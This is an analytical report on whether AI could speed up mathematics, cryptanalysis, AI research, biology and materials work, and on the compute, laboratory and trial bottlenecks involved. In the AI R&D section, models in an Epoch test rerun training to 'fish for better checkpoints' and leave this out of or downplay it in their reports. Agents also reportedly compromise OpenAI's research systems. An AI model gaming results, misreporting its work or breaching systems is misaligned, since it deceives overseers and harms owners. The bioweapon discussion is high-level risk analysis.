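A mathematician can find out whether a proof is correct without waiting for other people to react, as a persuader must. If the proof is in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer checks every step, much as it can check that a program lacks certain flaws. An AI can therefore try a huge number of ideas, discard the failures and be certain about the one that works, without needing a laboratory. Most proofs give nobody any power, though. Research on better AI could give far more, but it needs a lot of expensive chips.

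### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow obeying them could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it. If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 working years for one person.

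OpenAI's staff guided the agents by giving different versions of the problem to different groups and passing useful ideas between them. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents working on other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents produced about 300 billion tokens on all the problems they tried, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. The programmer Simon Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving the problem, according to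 Quanta Magazine. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

### When a proof gives power

The Navier–Stokes proof gives OpenAI prestige, but it does not let the company build a better aircraft or control the weather. Real fluids consist of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast, so the proof shows where the equations stop describing them. Most other mathematical results also bring prestige but little practical power. The main exceptions are results about how much work a computation takes, because banks, armies and technology companies depend on some computations being hard and others being easy.

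A cipher makes a message impractical to read without the key. One common kind uses a key of 128 binary digits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, so buying more machines would not make the search practical. A mathematical shortcut that left only 2⁶⁰ keys to try would let the same machine finish in just over a second.

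Mathematicians occasionally find such shortcuts. SIKE was a candidate in an American government competition to choose ciphers that could resist quantum computers. Cryptographers had studied the idea behind it for about a decade. In 2022, when hardly anyone was using SIKE yet, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, two researchers in Belgium, used a theorem from 1997 to recover a SIKE key in about an hour on a single processor core.

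Replacing a widely used cryptographic method can take decades. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues announced a weakness in SHA-1, which software used to check that files and digital signatures were genuine. A team from Google and a Dutch research institute carried out the first full attack in 2017, using about 6,500 years of processor time. The US standards agency's deadline for phasing out SHA-1 is the end of 2030. Anyone who secretly broke a widely used cipher might therefore have years to exploit it, and could also read messages they had stored earlier. They would still need to intercept the messages, which is much easier for a state that taps cables than for an AI with a rented computer.

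AI systems found new results in cryptography in 2026, but none of these results is publicly known to break the ciphers that protect banks or ordinary internet traffic. This is only weak evidence that no such break has been found, because whoever found one would gain most by hiding it, as wartime code-breakers did.

A much faster algorithm for a common task can also give power, because the same chips can then do more work. Training and running AI consist largely of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ operations to multiply two n-by-n matrices. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), OpenAI published a method in October 2026 that takes about n^2.25 operations, and in November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

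The exponent alone doesn't show how much work the new method saves, because it leaves out a constant multiplier. When n is 10,000, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion, which suggests a saving of 99.9%. If the method needs 1,000 times as many operations as n^2.25, it saves nothing at that size. Many earlier methods with record-low exponents had multipliers so large that nobody used them. The November proof also shows a limit to how far better methods can replace chips in this task.

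### Why AI research needs chips

Better AI would improve every route to power that depends on thinking. A researcher may come up with a new training method in an afternoon, but usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, while the final training of its models took 10%.

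OpenRSI, a project building tests for AI researchers, has three sample tasks. One run of each takes between 5,815 and 20,864 hours on a single Nvidia H100, a chip made for AI. If the work divided perfectly, the longest would take 109 days on eight chips or 21 hours on 1,000. A company with a large data centre could learn from the result and start its next experiment the following day, while a small group with eight chips would wait more than three months.

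### Can thinking replace experiments?

More thinking might reduce the need for chips, since a good researcher chooses experiments carefully and learns more from each. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They applied the production function for capital and thinking, with research computing as the capital, to data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

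In their basic model, they measure computing as the total amount a company uses for research. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during those years, and companies greatly increased the amount they used per employee. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means thinking can replace computing fairly easily.

The alternative model uses the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest AI models. Those AI models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive, even though computing became cheaper. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the alternative model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

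The difference is enormous. With equal weights on the two inputs, a hundredfold increase in thinking would raise research effort about 35-fold at an elasticity of 2.58 and not at all at zero. It also affects whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway improvement in its own algorithms, without any more chips. Whitfill and Wu describe progress with the equation

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

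where A is the quality of existing algorithms, F is research effort and θ is a constant. The number φ captures how past progress affects the next improvement, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for wasted effort when many researchers work at once.

If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu think is possible. If it is below 1, the fixed supply of chips eventually limits F, so an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. But if φ exceeded 1, a constant number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

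The data cannot settle which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, but testing the alternative model requires variation in that number. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing went to experiments suggests a very different ratio. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

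How far thinking can replace chips in AI research depends largely on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a model one thousandth of the full size is a reliable guide, a company can run 1,000 experiments for the price of one large one. Whitfill and Wu assume that the ability to predict from small experiments stays fixed. An AI that was better than people at this could partly replace chips with thinking even in their more pessimistic model.

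Researchers at AI companies have doubted that thinking alone would be enough. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five of them about a company that replaces each employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times faster than a person, which gives it 900 times as much thinking. The main conclusion was that computing power for experiments would probably still be a bottleneck.

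### When progress would sustain itself

Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI can find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this feedback loop must be for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or staff. The loop has to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. They estimate that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so each tripling of efficiency seems to take about three times the effort of the one before.

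They measure AI's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points. The loop sustains itself if those 7 points are enough to triple research effort, and for that each point must add about 15%. In their formula the condition is

1 × (extra research effort per point) × 6.5 > 1

where 1 is the estimated return to research and 6.5 is the number of points gained when algorithms become 2.72 times as efficient.

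Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained about 16 points since February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' answer is very likely too high. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

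So far, the loop therefore seems too weak to sustain itself. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest points may be worth more. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that coding agents' share of its research computing had grown 100-fold in six months.

A loop that passed the threshold could still stall. If a program already runs at half the speed a chip allows, AI can at most double its speed. AI might also improve quickly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and slowly at everything else. In that case, routes that need only a computer would speed up well before those that need laboratories or factories.

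Better algorithms may also bring the largest gains to developers with many chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that algorithms for the main stage of training became 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. At those rates, efficiency would grow 3.4 times over three years for a small developer and almost 16 times for a leading company.

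### How much AI speeds up its developers

The most direct measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers studied internal test results and data on computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. They found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

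The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of that acceleration. When researchers become more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy them more computing, which also speeds up progress. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, so doubling labour alone would speed up progress by only 46%.

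OpenAI has the same difficulty separating the two causes. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day its researchers worked. Experiments per researcher were the highest on record, but the company's supply of computing had also grown significantly. People still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

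### Rediscovering a training method

If AI could do all of AI research by itself, a small group with a good model would need far fewer experts. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method and gave each model 3,000 hours of chip time. It compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen.

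Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Fable 5's method did not improve performance. More generous scoring gave Sol 35%, but its method made training much slower and seemed to copy earlier work. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Fable 5's report mentioned its reruns only in passing, and Sol's report omitted its own.

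Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in training but still fell short of it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. The test covers only one discovery. Better-equipped agents might also do better, since 3,000 hours is less than one run of any of OpenRSI's sample tasks takes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

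Differences in how results can be checked probably explain much of the contrast with Navier–Stokes. Lean rejects a faulty proof however many times an agent submits it. The results of a training experiment depend partly on luck, so an agent that repeats a useless method often enough will eventually get a good score. Finding out whether the improvement is real then takes more chip time or a skilled person's time.

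### Other people's data centres

The Navier–Stokes agents needed OpenAI's data centres and a model more capable than any the company sold, but no laboratory. An outsider with $6.5 million therefore could not have paid to use the agents. In September 2026, only an actor that controlled a leading AI company's computers, by owning them or breaking into them, could take this route.

Owners can also cut off access. In July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to them fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the lost work. Restricting one model may therefore do little to slow research overall if its owner can use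 the same chips for something else.

People who rent AI also have to trust its owner with their ideas. OpenAI began its mathematical effort after hearing rumours about work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release. The company thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but cannot rule it out. Axios reports that the dispute raises doubts about whether researchers can safely use these companies' tools for unpublished discoveries.

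Proofs should become affordable to small groups fairly soon. If the cost of a fixed AI task falls fourfold a year, $6.5 million of work will cost about $100,000 in three years, provided somebody rents out a good enough model. Competing in AI research is unlikely to become similarly cheap, because the leading companies keep making their models and experiments larger.

| Reading | Mathematical proofs | AI research |
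|---|---|---|
| Cost of equipment to begin | A computer and the use of a model; about $6.5 million at public prices for a problem as hard as Navier–Stokes | Thousands of dollars of chip time for a small study; a large data centre to compete with the leading companies |
| Time per trial | Seconds to hours for a computer to check a proof | Hours to months, depending on the size of the experiment and the number of chips |
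| Trials in sequence | Many, but quick: the whole Navier–Stokes search took 88 hours | Many; small tests can run side by side, but large ones usually build on their results |
| Checking without touching the world | Complete, once the proof is in Lean | Partial: everything happens on computers, but luck can flatter a bad method and small models can mislead |
| Ceiling | Usually almost no direct power; very high for a secret break in a widely used cipher | Potentially very high, because better AI helps with other routes; limited by chips, data and rivals' progress |

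## Biology: living systems and laboratory time

Doubling the number of chips can often halve the length of a computing experiment, but biologists can't speed up cells by adding equipment. Baker's yeast divides roughly every 90 minutes and human cells in a dish about once a day. Growing a million cells from one takes 20 doublings, which is about 30 hours for yeast and 20 days for human cells. Researchers testing a drug meant to prevent heart attacks have to wait for untreated patients to have them.

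Living things also vary, so two dishes of the same cells, treated the same way, can give different results. Biologists therefore repeat experiments and average the results, but halving the random error in an average takes four times as many samples. A well-equipped laboratory can run those samples side by side. Experiments that build on one another must still run one after another, so their durations add up.

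A successful medicine can make its owner rich. Merck's cancer drug Keytruda brought in $29.5 billion in 2024, about three quarters of what Jane Street earned from trading the following year. A biological weapon would instead let its owner threaten people. Developing either takes some of the same laboratory skills, but a medicine has to pass many more tests.

### How long a drug takes

In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published a widely used breakdown of drug development. Its costs are in 2008 dollars and are for one candidate drug at each stage.

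| Stage | Years | Cost | Candidates that pass | What better thinking could save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and designing a molecule | 4.5 | $13.5 million | 51% | Much of the time |
| Tests on cells and animals | 1 | $5 million | 69% | Some failures, but little of the waiting |
| Phase I: safety in a small group of people | 1.5 | $15 million | 54% | Planning |
| Phase II: first real test of benefit | 2.5 | $40 million | 34% | Many failures, if it picks better drugs |
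| Phase III: confirmation in a large group | 2.5 | $150 million | 70% | Planning and recruitment, but not the follow-up |
| Regulators' review | 1.5 | $40 million | 91% | Writing the application, perhaps part of the review |

If AI did the first stage instantly, nine of the 13.5 years would remain, so the whole process would be only 1.5 times faster. Trials also seem to have become slower since 2010. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drug makers, puts the median length of clinical development at 10 years in 2025, compared with eight for the last four stages in the table. It blames slow recruitment, long trials and the gaps between trials. AI could probably shorten the gaps most easily, since companies spend much of that time analysing one trial and planning the next.

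Better thinking could save a lot of money by preventing failures. On Paul and colleagues' figures, about 12% of the drugs that enter human trials reach the market, while the industry group BIO found a rate of 7.9% for 2011 to 2020. Paul and colleagues' figures imply a cost of $873 million per approved drug, including the cost of failures. If better choices doubled the phase II pass rate to 68%, a company would need half as many candidates in phase II and each earlier stage. The cost per approved drug would fall to about $576 million, though each one would still take 13.5 years to develop.

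### Could discoveries come ten times faster?

Amodei predicts that powerful AI will deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks a few major discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Many of them are tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks talent is the scarce input, because the same few people make such discoveries repeatedly, often on small budgets. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

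Repeated success is weaker evidence of talent than it looks, because a scientist with one famous discovery gets money, equipment and good students, which help with the next. The value of CRISPR is obvious only in hindsight, since nobody knew in 1990 which of the many oddities in bacteria would prove useful. But that uncertainty partly supports Amodei, because millions of AI biologists could look into far more oddities than people can.

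Patients would still have to wait for trials even if discoveries came ten times faster. Researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in late 2023. With the same 11-year delay, ten times as many discoveries would eventually bring ten times as many treatments, but none would reach patients within the 5 to 10 years Amodei forecasts. His forecast for medicine can therefore come true only if trials become much shorter and discovery becomes faster.

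Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so he expects trials of more effective drugs to be faster. Smaller effects do require larger trials. A typical trial needs about 16/d² patients in each of its two groups, where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. If d is 0.2, the trial needs about 800 patients in total, which would take 40 months to recruit at 20 a month. If d is 0.8, it needs about 50, which would take two and a half months.

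A large effect doesn't make safety testing much faster. If a side effect affects one person in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 people on the drug to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If the harm takes two years to appear, finding it takes at least two years. Doctors may accept that uncertainty in a treatment for a fatal cancer, but not in a vaccine for healthy children.

COVID-19 vaccines are the best example of how fast the process can go. Moderna designed its vaccine in two days in January 2020, helped by years of earlier research on related viruses, and American regulators authorised it 11 months later. Instant design would have saved only two days, and governments had already sped up much of the remaining work by paying for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Amodei argues that regulators could have approved such vaccines in about two months. Even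 if he is right, few diseases spread fast enough for a trial to produce results that quickly.

### What AI had changed by 2026

AI's clearest success in biology came in 2020, when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. A single measurement could take months or years. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for about 200 million proteins, and in 2024 two of its scientists shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold depended on a great deal of earlier physical work, because DeepMind trained it on more than 100,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over about five decades. Researchers also can't tell from a protein's shape whether blocking the protein will help a patient. Companies mostly find that out in phase II clinical trials.

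Early trial results for AI-discovered drugs fit that pattern. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 21 of the 24 such drugs that had completed phase I had succeeded, a far higher rate than usual. Four of the ten that had completed phase II had succeeded, which is about the usual rate. Ten drugs are too few to be sure, but AI may be better at designing safe molecules than at predicting which ones will treat a disease.

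The best-known example is rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target protein and design the molecule, and had a candidate in about 18 months. In a trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost about 20. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups, and its results came out about six years after the project began. Insilico saved roughly three years of design time compared with the figure in the table, but still had to wait for trial results in patients.

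AI's effect on drug development is hard to see across the industry. IQVIA found a promising difference in success rates for programmes that used AI at smaller drug companies. The companies chose which programmes used AI, so some of the difference may come from better-run firms or easier diseases. Overall success rates held steady, and development times matched the longest of the past decade.

### Laboratories run by AI

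AI can also choose experiments and have robots carry them out. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project with Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company that lets customers use its robotic laboratory over the internet. The goal was a cheaper way to make proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, software checked that the robots could perform them, and the robots ran them. GPT-5 then used the results to plan the next batch.

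Over six rounds, the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The ingredients for a gram of protein ended up costing $422, down from a previous best of $698, according to SynBioBeta. The project's paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports a 27% higher yield. Because the comparison is with an earlier published recipe, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's ideas and how much from running 36,000 tests.

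The work took six months, according to R&D World, or about a month per round. Yet scientists can measure the results of such reactions the same day, so most of the month must have gone on other work, such as preparing materials or fixing problems. The project also avoided biology's slowest step by leaving out living cells. It covered one protein, and people still had to handle the ingredients and improve the procedures.

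Later systems still need people. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into experiments on DNA. People built the laboratory, prepared its materials, fixed some equipment failures and interpreted some results. But Turner points out that the person making the request need not be one of these people. A customer with no skill could use the workers' skill, which would help beginners with bad intentions as well as good ones.

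### Novices in a real laboratory

AI models do very well on written biology tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Someone trying to cause harm would also have to do the laboratory work by hand.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants attempted five tasks that together represent the skills needed to produce a virus, using harmless substitutes. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off, and the other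 76 to use the internet without AI.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few completions, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The people with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

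Experts and experienced forecasters had expected AI to matter much more. On average, they predicted success rates on the core tasks of 27% with AI and 12% without. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports what forecasters thought it would mean if a future trial found that AI made success five times as likely. They associated that result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it suggests they thought laboratory skill was only one of several obstacles.

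The AI caused some of the trial's failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the conversations and notebooks from one task. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got far enough to request materials, but only 29 were following a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, though models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes.

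If all 60 had followed a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who found a workable plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, the trial is a poor guide to what newer models can do. It may also overstate the danger, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, let participants practise the tasks separately, and didn't require anyone to join the steps into a complete project.

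### Skills that instructions leave out

*Tacit knowledge* is practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put into words, such as knowing by feel when dough is properly kneaded. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how a skilled person moves and what healthy cells look like.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues that tacit knowledge is the main reason biological weapons are hard to make. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she points out that much of it belongs to teams rather than individuals. Each member knows part of how the work is done, and when the team breaks up, the shared skill mostly disappears. Her strongest example is a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan that took five years to produce a weapon designed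 in Russia, despite receiving detailed instructions and samples. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the original scientists came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took three more years of experiments.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the idea of a tacit knowledge barrier lumps easy skills together with hard ones. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic hand techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, and can learn to follow a whole procedure in weeks to months, but needs years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. They worry that security planners rely too much on inexperience to stop attackers. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also warn that this reliance creates a false sense of security.

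The laboratory trial gives each side some support. More than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow cells, which the trial's designers had expected to be hard, but almost nobody completed the core tasks. Long projects often fail even when each step usually works. If a project has ten steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole project succeeds 11% of the time. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, the project would succeed 35% of the time, so modest help at every step could matter a great deal. Real groups can repeat a failed step, but only if they notice the failure and still have the time and materials.

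### Aum Shinrikyo and the Soviet programme

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, made the largest known attempt by a private group to develop biological weapons. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral research in virology. The cult worked on biological weapons on and off from 1990 and tried repeatedly to use them, but apparently never made anyone ill with them. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* counts ten failed attempts.

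The same cult killed more than a dozen people with a chemical weapon on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the cult, attributed the difference partly to tacit knowledge. He said a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

Bleek thinks the cult's carelessness contributed about as much to its failure as the difficulty of the work. It kept producing material without checking that the earlier steps had succeeded. AI might have helped with that, since a capable adviser would probably have told the cult to check. But AI could not have prevented the delays caused by the need for secrecy. After police arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the cult feared a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities, and did not seriously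 resume biological work until 1992.

The Soviet Union had far more capital and staff. Its secret programme continued for nearly two decades after the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and had nearly 50 institutes and production sites and five military facilities, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* reports that the programme had thousands of scientists and capabilities far beyond those of any other known programme. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) concludes that such programmes rarely achieve the expected results, however much is invested. The Soviet case suggests that enough money and people can still slowly produce dangerous weapons. An accidental release at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people.

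The programme seems to have brought the Soviet government little power over other countries, because a secret weapon deters nobody and the government could not openly threaten to use one it had promised not to have. Biological weapons are also hard to aim. A disease that spreads can reach the attacker's own people, which gives states and most groups a strong reason not to use one. An AI would not fall ill, but it would lose the people who run its power stations and repair its computers.

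### Harm without clinical trials

A drug company has to show that its product helps patients and rarely harms them. In Paul and colleagues' breakdown, the human trials and review take up eight of the 13.5 years of development. Somebody who wants to cause harm needs neither, so thinking could make up a larger share of the remaining work. The laboratory work still takes time, and a secret group can't openly ask outside experts why an experiment failed.

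Equipment is probably less of an obstacle than it was for Aum Shinrikyo. Commercial laboratories run experiments for paying customers, so an AI or a person without a laboratory could in principle hire one. The Belfer Center at Harvard sees the main risk in the combination of AI models, biological data and manufacturing services, which together can turn a digital design into a physical product. The remaining protection depends partly on how carefully laboratories and manufacturers check orders and customers.

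Defenders can't skip clinical trials, because a vaccine against a new disease has to be safe enough to give to millions of healthy people. Even Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took 11 months. An attacker might need years to prepare, but if nobody noticed, defenders would start work only after people fell ill.

| Reading | Medicine | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of equipment to begin | A rented laboratory for early research; about $873 million per approved drug, counting failures | Uncertain: Aum Shinrikyo had millions of dollars and failed, while the Soviet programme used dozens of sites; rented laboratories may lower the cost |
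| Time per trial | Days to weeks for cells; months for animals; years for patients | Days to weeks for laboratory steps |
| Trials in sequence | Many, ending with three phases of human trials | Many, but no human trials or approval; one Soviet plant took five years even with detailed instructions |
| Checking without touching the world | Good for protein shapes; poor for whether a drug helps patients | Poor: AI advice can be wrong, and written tests overstate practical skill |
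| Ceiling | Tens of billions of dollars a year for the best-selling drug | Possibly mass death, but little control over the result and little lasting power |

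## Materials: from predicted compounds to products

New materials don't need clinical trials, and a laboratory can often make a sample in a day or two. But an actor gains power from a new material only by putting it into batteries, engines or computer chips that rivals need or can't match. First, somebody has to predict the compound, make a sample, learn to make the material reliably and then produce it at scale. AI has greatly reduced the work of prediction, but the later steps still depend on furnaces, long tests and factories.

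### Predicting a compound

Researchers usually predict a new crystal by calculating its energy. They use an approximation called density functional theory because solving the equations of quantum mechanics exactly would take far too long. They expect the crystal to be stable if no combination of other compounds of the same elements has a lower energy.

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, an AI system trained on such calculations, had predicted 2.2 million new crystals and rated about 380,000 of them as stable. Earlier work had identified about 48,000 stable crystals. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's crystals. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) checked a random sample of the 380,000 and found none that was credible, new and useful, according to 404 Media, though they expected the full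 list to contain some novel compounds. Silicon Republic reports that DeepMind stood by "all claims" in its paper. The two sides were partly arguing about different things, because DeepMind had predicted stability, which does not guarantee that a crystal is useful.

In a more direct test of such predictions, physicists at the University of Florida tried to make 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*). Only three formed a predicted structure and were new to science. A fourth formed a new structure, but not the predicted one. Ten came out disordered, with atoms of different elements mixed in positions that the calculation had assigned to one element.

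Predictions can be much more reliable in familiar chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a study by Gautier and others, who searched one well-understood family of compounds and made 15 of the 16 compounds they tried. In a similar study of sulfides and selenides, none of the 15 candidates formed. A better thinker could choose targets more wisely, but would still need a laboratory to test which predictions were right.

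### Making a sample

Gerbrand Ceder's group at Berkeley built the A-Lab to test predictions faster. Robots there mix and heat powders, and AI interprets the X-ray patterns of the products. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

Ordered and disordered crystals can have very similar X-ray patterns, and other chemists thought the A-Lab's software had confused the two. Leeman and others re-examined the data and concluded that none of the 41 compounds was new. They judged that about two thirds were probably disordered compounds that were already known, and chemists had already reported most of the others. According to Chemistry World, Ceder replied in December 2023 that a person could analyse the samples better, but that the aim had been to show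 what an autonomous laboratory could do.

In 2026 the A-Lab team cut its count of compounds made to 36 out of 57. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily to science. They also found four results inconclusive and dropped a compound that had mistakenly been in the software's training data. The robots had still made most of the compounds they attempted, which is good evidence for automation but doesn't do much to show that AI can discover materials.

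A newer version of the laboratory works in nitrogen because its ingredients react with air. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) used it to look for a solid that lithium ions can move through easily, which could replace the flammable liquid in batteries. The laboratory made 352 samples in 53 days, and AI agents running on GPT-5 chose most of them. One of the agents' first 75 samples met the team's standard, compared with four of their last 75. The agents may have learned something, but a difference this small could easily be luck. The best samples had a conductivity of about 0.14 millisiemens per centimetre, and solid batteries generally need about 1.

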